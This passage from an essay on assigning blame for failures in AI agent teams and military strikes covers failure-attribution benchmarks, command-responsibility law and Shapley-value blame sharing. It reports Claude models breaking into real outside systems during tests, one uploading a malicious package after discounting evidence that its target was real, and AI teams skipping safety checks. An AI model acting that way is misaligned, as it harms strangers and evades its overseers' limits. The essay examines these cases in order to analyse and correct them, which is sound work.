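Later methods are much better at finding the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible and traces which agents used which information. A model then marks where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. The method also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure.

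With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answers, this method found the step in 50 per cent of failures by the automatically built teams and 33 per cent of those by the hand-built team. It found the agent in 67 and 74 per cent respectively. The figures for steps were the best in the researchers' comparison of 11 methods, but the lead was small, at two of 58 logs for the hand-built team.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialised model instead. It found the responsible agent 81 per cent of the time and the step 63 per cent on test cases from the same collection as its training data, but only 46 and 20 per cent on Who&When, without further training. Someone who bought such a tool because of its first scores could be badly disappointed by its performance on their own agents. The small model's predictions were still useful to a larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large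 language model, found the step in 22 per cent of the Who&When cases on its own and in 43 per cent when it was also given those predictions. This is close to the 45 per cent that Liao and colleagues' method achieves over both sets combined. None of these headline figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what is now possible.

Failures in the Who&When benchmark are hard to trace partly because its logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's failures from those logs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures by three systems. It includes each agent's full input, its instructions and tools, and a copy of the system that investigators can rerun.

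| What the investigating model could use | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

In these tests, the investigating model had the correct answer to each task. Having the inputs helped it far more than rerunning the system did, which is good evidence for storing them. Likewise, a log of the shootdown that recorded only outputs would not show that the F-15 pilots had never received the helicopters' flight times.

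### Testing the earliest-error rule on the Black Hawks

The rule of naming the earliest decisive error works well when one early mistake spoils everything after it. The shootdown is a harder test because several people could have prevented it. The table lists the possible corrections roughly in order of time. The judgments are rough because nobody can rerun that morning's events to test them.

| Correction | Would it have saved the helicopters? |
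|---|---|
| The F-15 pilots receive the helicopters' flight times | Probably |
| The helicopter crews switch to the zone's frequency | Probably not, because of the different radios |
| The helicopter crews switch to code 52 | Unclear, since code 42 should also have produced a reply |
| A controller answers either call by mentioning friendly helicopters | Almost certainly |
| The lead pilot reports to the Airborne Command Element | Hard to predict, according to GAO |
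| The Airborne Command Element orders the fighters to wait | Probably, if they obeyed |
| The lead pilot makes a second, closer pass | Probably |
| The wingman says that he cannot identify the helicopters | Probably, unless the lead pilot had already decided |

The rule selects the first correction that would have been enough to prevent the failure, so responsibility falls on whoever failed to send the flight times. If the trace began only when the fighters entered the zone, responsibility would fall on a controller on the radar aircraft instead. The result depends on when the recording starts, though neither trace assigns responsibility to the two men who fired.

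The definition also leaves some doubt about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that means everyone afterwards does the right thing, almost any early correction would save the helicopters, because the lead pilot would identify them properly. Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the corrected step, which is the more sensible reading, but the investigator then has to predict how a hurried pilot would have reacted to a schedule he never saw.

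Silence causes another problem, because Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Four people on the radar aircraft had access to information that friendly aircraft were near the F-15s' contacts, and none of them told the pilots. A log would have no entry for that omission, and the rule cannot assign it to four people at once.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. In the shootdown, this places responsibility at the end of the sequence, with the wingman if he replied while the lead pilot was still deciding, and with the lead pilot if he had already made up his mind. Whether the lead pilot had already decided was the question at the wingman's hearing, and two competent inquiries answered it differently.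 Even after the first missile was fired, the second was not inevitable.

Both rules were designed to give each failed run a single label so that automated methods can be scored. An investigator who wants to prevent the next failure should instead keep the whole list of corrections that would probably have worked. Naming only the earliest correction would have left the radar crew's silence and the pilots' hasty identification unaddressed.

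Naming one agent and one step also describes the "tally two" failure poorly, because the wingman gave an ambiguous answer and the lead pilot did not ask what he meant. Replacing either man might not have helped for long. It would be better to give pilots one fixed phrase for "I identify them as hostile" and another for "I can see them but cannot identify them". In the database team, the corresponding repair is to make the planner forward workers' warnings unchanged.

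### Judging decisions when the result comes late

People who supervise AI agents often see only how a task ended, and may then change the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this by analysing how 26 people played a naval game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between attacking an enemy carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Each player played six games and saw a final score after each one.

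Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and in batches, but players scored better when they sent them late and gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less, so after a bad game players could have gained most by departing from the defence adviser's recommendations.

Many players who kept the same defensive strategy changed their attacks instead. Those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad result, and were much less likely to switch after a good one. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and held aircraft back in reserve, without changing how they used the defending aircraft. Large losses also made players more cautious overall, although a riskier defence would have worked better.

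The experiment is small, and its evidence for what players blamed is what they changed. The difficulty varied between games, so some players may have been adapting to a different opponent. No group received immediate feedback on each decision, so the results cannot show that the delay caused the mistake. But they do show that a change made after a failure is weak evidence of what caused the failure. A manager who penalised the second worker for the lost customer records might be making the same mistake as these players.

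## Deciding whether the individual, the unit, the command or the designer answers

People far from a failure could often have prevented it. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force court-martialled only an officer from the radar aircraft. The operation's senior officers received letters at most, although confusion at their headquarters had contributed to the shootdown. Investigators need a way to decide when responsibility should move from the person who acted to a superior, the organisation or the equipment's designer.

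### What a superior knew, controlled and did afterwards

To decide whether responsibility moves upward, it helps to ask what the superior knew or should have known, what the superior could control, and whether the superior acted once the facts came out. Suppose the manager of the database team had read two earlier traces in which the planner dropped a warning. She knew about the danger and could have rewritten the planner's instructions in minutes, but she left them alone. Most of the responsibility for the lost records would be hers. If she had never seen such a trace, we would ask whether she should have looked. If head office had locked the instructions, we would ask the same questions about head office.

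Lawyers disagree about how much "should have known" demands. In a 2001 case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior was liable under the tribunal's rules only if information available to him would have put him on notice. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read their own statute as stricter, so that a superior could be liable for negligently failing to find out. The stricter reading suits AI teams better because a company chooses what its program records, and under the tribunal's reading a manager could protect herself by turning off the logs.

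The case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, shows why control matters. His troops killed thousands of civilians while American attacks were breaking up his army and its communications. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control his troops, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that the United States had done its best to destroy Yamashita's control and was now condemning him for losing it.

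A superior's conduct after an event is weaker evidence about the event itself. A general who hides a massacre may have had no chance to prevent it. But he could have investigated it, and he answers separately for failing to do so.

### Criminal command responsibility and administrative accountability

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, turns the three tests into conditions for criminal guilt. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control them properly. He is liable only if he knew or should have known that they were committing the crimes or about to do so, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to the authorities. The standard is more lenient for civilian superiors, such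 as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Article 28 applies only if subordinates committed a crime. If a gunner destroys a clinic through an honest and reasonable mistake, he has committed no war crime. His commander therefore can't be liable for failing to prevent one, however badly he ran the headquarters, though the Army could still remove him for that.

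| | Criminal command responsibility | Administrative accountability |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Subordinates committed a crime | Any serious failure in the command |
| What the superior knew | Knew or should have known of the crimes | May have known nothing |
| What the superior controlled | Effective control over the offenders | Formal command is usually enough |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Greater weight of the evidence |
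| Likely consequence | Prison | Reprimand, removal or a lost promotion |

It is hard to convict a distant commander, even when the crimes are beyond dispute. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia that murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later, its appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country, and held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure to prevent or punish crimes.

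### Kunduz and the Brereton inquiry

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off hurriedly without a full briefing, and their electronic link for updates had failed. When the coordinates they received pointed to an open field, they chose the nearest large building that matched the description. Shortly before firing, they gave the hospital's position to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the hospital was on the list of protected sites.

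US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found errors by the crew, the ground commander and the headquarters. It concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative measures such as reprimands, counselling and removal from command, but no one was tried. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the punishments inadequate and wanted an independent inquiry.

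The investigators were right to look beyond the crew, since the headquarters had the list and could have stopped the attack. But they found no underlying crime, which command responsibility requires, so their conclusion also protected everyone above the crew from criminal liability.

Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve major general, led a four-year inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan. His 2020 report found credible information that they had deliberately and unlawfully killed 39 people, and that 25 current or former personnel had taken part or helped. Brereton placed most of the blame on patrol commanders, usually corporals or sergeants. He found no evidence that the officers above them knew of the killings or were recklessly indifferent to them. He still held the troop, squadron and task group commanders morally responsible for what happened under their command, whether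 or not they were personally at fault. He did not extend that responsibility to more senior headquarters because he judged that they lacked enough control over the force.

Brereton placed responsibility rather low in the chain of command. Senior officers in Australia did not control what a patrol did in a village, but they and the government decided how often the same small force went back to Afghanistan. They could also have asked why so many of the dead were supposedly found with weapons or radios.

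The unit's citation, an honour for the whole task force, caused a longer dispute. Brereton recommended revoking it, and the chief of the defence force, Angus Campbell, at first agreed. Peter Dutton, then defence minister, overruled him in 2021 because about 3,000 people held the honour and most had done nothing wrong. In 2024 his successor, Richard Marles, kept the citation but withdrew medals from several officers who had held command. Marles's decision fits the three tests better, because those officers had some control over the patrols and most holders of the citation had none. One could still defend revoking the citation as a judgment that the task force as a whole did not deserve it.

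### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to more than 180. The school shares a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that those buildings were a lawful target. A wall had separated the school from the compound for about ten years.

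American officials have said little on the record about the cause. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By June he was saying that "nobody did that on purpose", and in July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame. However, an unnamed official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck.

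The only detailed public finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission thought the Americans had aimed at the school building without properly verifying what it was. It called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

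This legal approach differs from the one Central Command took after Kunduz. If a war crime requires knowledge that the building is protected, an attacker who never checks is safe from prosecution, but if recklessness is enough, the attacker is liable for consciously running a serious risk. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds" for its findings, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial. A prosecution would also need a court with jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

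### What unnamed sources say about the target

Almost everything else about the cause comes from anonymous sources. In March, they described a preliminary military inquiry to The New York Times (2026). By their account, Central Command relied on a Defense Intelligence Agency database in which an outdated entry still treated the school building as part of the naval compound. An official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Two officials gave The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) the same preliminary finding of American responsibility. These accounts agree, but they are not three independent confirmations, because they describe one inquiry and may come from overlapping sources.

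Later reports disagree about why the correct information was not used. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but investigators found that the targeting staff missed it because two computer systems were not connected. Three CNN sources described a more serious failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the software used to develop targets displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* quotes the warning that officers reportedly received, that targets "needed to be re-vetted".

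Both accounts could be true, but they place responsibility on different people. If the analyst's note was in a system that planners could not see, the people who designed and maintained the systems bear the most responsibility. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings reached people who could have delayed the strikes.

A commander might reply that a general warning about old data did not tell him that this building was a school. That is a fair defence against a charge of knowingly attacking a school, but a poor one against a charge of recklessness. Suppose that 300 targets rested on old entries and that 1 in 100 of those sites had since passed into civilian use. Striking all 300 would hit three civilian sites on average, with a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. The commander would not know which sites were civilian, but he would know that the list probably included at least one.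 The real numbers are not public, and the risk depends heavily on them. With ten old entries and the same error rate, the chance of hitting a civilian site would be about 10 per cent.

In September, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summed up the causes as "a cascade of preventable failures". His newsletter draws on a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than his text, which presents AI as one cause among several. The staffing cuts could move responsibility higher than any officer on the strike, since Erfan reports that one of the depleted offices was responsible for protecting civilians, and an individual planner has no say over the size of that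 office.

### AI's part in the strike

The Pentagon used an AI-assisted program, the Maven Smart System, throughout the campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged relying on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Its maker, Palantir, had built Anthropic's language model, Claude, into the system. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether any AI model or data program was to blame.

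Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the strike. Nobody has shown publicly whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, ranked it or only displayed an entry that people had already approved. We also don't know whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. The article points out that newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but that without a comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

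Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts are less opposed than they sound, because people decide how much to rely on a program. If a database wrongly lists a site as a "naval compound", an AI system that reads the entry will repeat the error, as a clerk would. Maven's larger effect may have been on speed. Semafor describes it as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes, which lets a headquarters approve more targets than its staff can check. The officers who set that pace would be responsible for it, and so would the designers if they let users approve an old entry without confirming it.

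### How the Pentagon handled the Minab inquiry

According to Lawfare, a legal analysis site, the Pentagon opened an investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, the procedure described earlier, and gave it to a general outside the chain of command of those involved. This was a better start than at Baghuz, where the unit that ordered the strike assessed it first. But appointing an independent investigator did not protect the later stages of the process. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command had held the general's findings since April.

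Central Command also never ordered the third stage of battle damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts study all the relevant imagery and other evidence. The first two stages had indicated American responsibility within a week. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They also said that only a handful of officers could see what the investigator had learned from interviews. Other commanders, who were still launching strikes, could have used that information. An unnamed official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed more examination.

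Cohen's sources offered another explanation. In 2025 a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the head of the agency that produced it later lost his job. If analysts and commanders concluded that unwelcome findings could end their careers, they could have been discouraged from starting a review without anyone ordering a cover-up. Just Security quotes a retired service member who said that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry".

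In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators proposed withholding much of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he handed over overdue reports, including the one from this investigation (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

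By early December, after the elections, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released the report. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *'They never came home'* (2026) that bereaved families had meanwhile begun to testify in a civil court in Tehran. The court can hear their testimony, but it is unlikely to obtain the American targeting records.

From what we know, the database's keepers probably share responsibility for the wrong entry. If CNN's sources are right, the strongest case is against whoever approved the strikes after seeing the warnings. Those officers would answer for their own decisions, so holding them responsible wouldn't require the doctrine of command responsibility. But a few unnamed sources would be weak evidence even for a reprimand. The interviews could settle the matter, but Central Command, whose officers may be at fault, has controlled access to them.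 Its conduct since April therefore counts against it on the third test, whatever the report eventually finds about the morning of the strike.

### The responsibility gap

In every published account of Minab, someone could have checked but did not. Philosophers have worried about a harder case, in which a machine does serious harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible because he can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it works, so the manufacturer cannot predict everything it will do and the operator may be unable to intervene in time. If responsibility requires control and nobody has enough control over the machine, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

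Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon decides to kill soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned about its limits, and they designed it to make choices they could not foresee. The commander sent it into battle, but the machine chose its own targets. Sparrow thought that nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using these weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

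Sparrow's argument is weakest where he treats unpredictability as an excuse. A commander who fires artillery near a town doesn't know where each shell will land, but he knows roughly how widely they will scatter and answers for taking the risk. Sparrow accepted this comparison for ordinary weapons but argued that it fails as weapons become more autonomous. His argument seems right only if nobody could have estimated how often the weapon would go wrong. Once a developer has tested a system 10,000 times, people can know its failure rate even if they can't predict any one failure.

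Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The proposal resembles the Army's rule that commanders answer for everything their command does. It ensures that someone is accountable but does not explain why that person is to blame. If the officer took every reasonable precaution, her agreement to accept responsibility does not show that she did anything wrong, and punishing her may satisfy the public without correcting anything.

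Others hold the designers responsible. Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that a machine's apparent decisions express the earlier decisions of the people who made it. This works well when the harm follows from a choice somebody could have made differently, such as leaving a known fault in place. It works less well for a language model, because thousands of people contribute to its training data and software, most of them cannot foresee its behaviour, and the customer who gives it tools may matter more than any of them. Carefully designed parts can also combine into a dangerous system. Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of the opposite error of blaming the nearest human operator for a system he barely controlled.

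The organisation itself could also bear responsibility. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a significant choice, can form judgments about that choice and controls what it does. They support this with cases in which a group's decision differs from what most of its members think. This could happen when three reviewers examine a proposed strike that is permissible only if the building is military and no civilians are inside.

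| | Is the building military? | Is it free of civilians? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If headquarters has its three reviewers vote on each of the first two questions and combines the answers, it will approve a strike that two of them would reject. Each reviewer may have answered carefully, but the voting procedure is at fault, and investigators who look only for a careless reviewer would miss that.

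The idea that a group can itself be responsible explains why an army or a company can owe an apology and compensation even when no member deserves blame. But a group can act only through people, so someone still has to decide who will change the procedure, and guilty members may use the organisation to avoid blame. The idea is also hard to extend to an AI team. Four agents can form judgments and act on them together, but they have no money to pay compensation and may cease to exist when the program stops, so the company that runs them is the more plausible group agent.

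The gap is therefore mainly one of blame. A company can decide before a run who will answer for it, and it can correct the system without proving that anyone was at fault. Some harms may still be nobody's fault, as with some natural disasters. That possibility is a reason to limit what agents can do in settings where nobody can estimate how they will fail, but it rarely excuses the people who deployed them from answering questions.

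### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it had to divide responsibility between the models and its own test arrangements. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

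Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) treated the misconfiguration as only a partial explanation. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The harm required both failures. A reckless model would have attacked only a simulation if the test had been sealed off from the internet. Even with internet access, a cautious model would have stopped when the evidence suggested that its target was real. An investigator who looked only for the earliest decisive error would blame the configuration and leave the model's recklessness uncorrected, while one who blamed only the agent that attacked would retrain the model but might leave the next test connected.

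The knowledge test applies differently to the models and the people who set up their tests. Those people could have checked the connection before the model started, and they were responsible for sealing the network. The models had a real excuse because the people they worked for had told them something false, much as false information was an excuse for the captain of the Vincennes. But the excuse weakens as contrary evidence accumulates. A model that finds signs of a real company's system loses little by pausing, but if it wrongly assumes the system is simulated, it may harm strangers who never agreed to the test.

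Because a model cannot compensate those strangers, calling its behaviour reckless does not relieve Anthropic of accountability. The company trained the model, ran the tests and chose what to tell it. Unlike an army that blames a contractor's software, Anthropic would be responsible as designer even if it escaped responsibility as commander. It disclosed the incidents and criticised its own models, which counts in its favour on the third test. But it also wrote the assessment, so the conflict of interest that arose at Baghuz exists here too.

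Calling a model reckless is still useful because it identifies something to correct. A model should remain cautious even when told "this is a simulation", and developers can train for that by including tests in which the statement is false. They should correct the network separately, because with a better-behaved model the network's fault would go unnoticed until someone tested a worse one.

### Why nobody in a team may check

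Responsibility can also be lost among equals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks to find out why the teams could act less safely. It traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams checked less, and when they met a problem they more often ignored it or passed it to someone else.

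John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated a human version of this in 1968. They had students hear, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the fit ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who believed there were four others. If listeners had decided independently at these rates, the chance that nobody helped would have been 15 per cent with one listener, 14 per cent with two and 16 per cent with five, so the extra people would have added almost no safety.

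In a model from game theory, adding potential checkers can make it more likely that nobody checks a plan. Suppose any agent can check the plan but loses c by doing so, and every agent gains b if at least one of them checks, where b is larger than c. Each would rather another agent did the checking. If all of them are equally likely to check and none can do better by changing its behaviour, each skips the check with probability (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)), where N is the number of agents and is at least two. The chance that nobody checks is (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). The table uses c/b = 0.1.

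| Number of agents | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |

If a company measures how reliably one agent checks and assumes that five would be safer, using five could make the team less safe. The model assumes that agents weigh the benefits and drawbacks of checking, but language models may neglect checks because they learned the habit from human writing or because each reads its role too narrowly. The remedy could be similar in either case.

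Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, which is understandable, because a conversation gives every agent another chance to assume that someone else has looked. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both make it clearer who has to do what. Thomas Moriarty found a similar effect on a New York beach in 1975, when he staged thefts of a portable radio. Of the people the owner had asked to watch it, 95 per cent stepped in, compared with 20 per cent of those the owner had spoken to about something else.

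The benefit of having a safety lead in a team of AI agents probably comes from making one agent look for problems. Unlike a military commander, that agent cannot bear the consequences if it misses one, and the company remains responsible.

Appointing a safety lead also achieves nothing if the lead lacks access, as the database team's checker showed. The lead would need to see the workers' original reports and have the power to halt a deletion. Other agents might then leave all the checking to the lead, so each worker should keep the duty to report what it sees. Someone in the company also has to review what the lead blocks and what it allows, because if the lead stops working, a manager who appointed it and never read its reports should have known.

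## Dividing blame in numbers when the facts are uncertain

When several people or agents share responsibility for a failure, someone may need to say how much belongs to each. Two contractors might have to split a compensation bill, or a developer might have to decide how strongly to penalise each member of an AI team. Computer scientists have proposed exact formulas for this, but all of them depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and investigators can rarely be sure of that.

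### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. This test fails when there were more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), avoid this problem by counting the fewest other things that would have to change to make the act decisive. If that number is k, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

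In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has a degree of 1. These six degrees add up to 6 because each one measures how close an act came to being decisive, and several acts can be decisive at once.

The same calculation can reveal weak safeguards before anything goes wrong, because a check with a degree of 1 for the safe result has no backup. If any one of three checks would have been enough to keep a system safe, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system could have survived the failure of any two.

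The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the investigator records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the investigator also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's is then 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator considers a case in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. Someone investigating two missiles fired at the same vehicle would face the same choice.

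The measure resembles ordinary judgment. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people rate each player's responsibility for the result of a group game, and the measure predicted the ratings well. This is evidence of how people assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that they assign it correctly.

### Degree of blame

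The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, including those the agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent thought possible, multiply the probability of each by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, and add the results.

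Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each man thought he had a one in ten chance of firing it, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the man who fired it had been wrongly certain that he had a blank, his responsibility would still be 1, but his blame would be 0.

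If blame depends on what an agent believed, an agent could reduce its blame by avoiding information. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is based on what he believed, but high if it is based on what he would have believed after reading the medical literature and measuring the patient's blood pressure. They leave it to a court to choose which standard to use. The second is better when the check was easy and part of the job, as it was for the adviser on the Vincennes who never looked at his altitude readout.

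The database case shows why blame has to be measured separately from responsibility. Any one of five corrections would have saved the customer records, so the planner, both workers, the checker and the engineer each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the second worker, which had a valid order, thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the copy was incomplete, its degree of blame is 0.001. If the planner, which had read the warnings, put the chance of an incomplete copy at 20 per cent and the chance that the checker would miss the problem at 50 per cent, its degree of blame is 0.1. If the planner should have known that the checker could not see the old database, its degree of blame rises to 0.2.

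These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. An investigator could give the model the planner's stored input many times and ask how likely the copy was to be incomplete. But the answers might not reflect whatever led the planner to drop the warning.

### The Shapley value

A compensation bill has a fixed total, so degrees of responsibility that add up to 2 or 6 cannot divide it directly. The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, we hypothetically correct the agents' behaviour one agent at a time and measure how much each correction improves the result. An agent's share is the average improvement from correcting that agent, across all possible orders.

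Let n be the number of agents, and let v(S) be the improvement from correcting a group S while everyone else behaves as they did. If s is the number of agents in S, agent i's share is

φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

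Suppose a fraudulent payment goes through because a lead agent and two helpers, A and B, all failed to act. The lead could have stopped it alone. The helpers could also have stopped it, but only if both had objected.

We can correct the three agents in six orders. In four of them, correcting the lead stops the payment. In the other two, both helpers come before the lead, and correcting the second helper stops it. The Shapley shares are therefore 2/3 for the lead and 1/6 for each helper. The degrees of responsibility are 1 for the lead, which was already decisive, and 1/2 for each helper, which would have become decisive if the other had objected.

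The two methods differ because the degree of responsibility depends on the easiest way for an agent to become decisive, while Shapley values average each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added, and must add up to the whole loss. Shapley values are better for dividing a bill. They would split a loss of $60,000 into shares of $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000. Developers also use them to divide a team's reward in training.

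The degree of responsibility is better for deciding whose conduct to examine, because Shapley shares become tiny in large groups. If ten helpers had all needed to object, each would have a Shapley share of 1/110, and an investigator who ignored shares below 5 per cent would excuse all ten. Each helper's degree of responsibility would be 1/10, which is above that cutoff.

### Choosing between methods

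*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with four other methods of dividing blame in teams that make a series of decisions. For a group S of team members, it defines v(S) as how much better the team would have done if they had made the best choices available, given how the others behaved.

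Under "marginal contribution", each agent's blame is what it could have gained by changing alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without charging any group for more than its members could have prevented by themselves. "Average participation", which Triantafyllou and colleagues devised, takes each possible group, splits the loss it could have prevented among the members who matter, and averages over the groups. Applied to the fraudulent payment, the methods give these shares:

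| Method | Lead | Each helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
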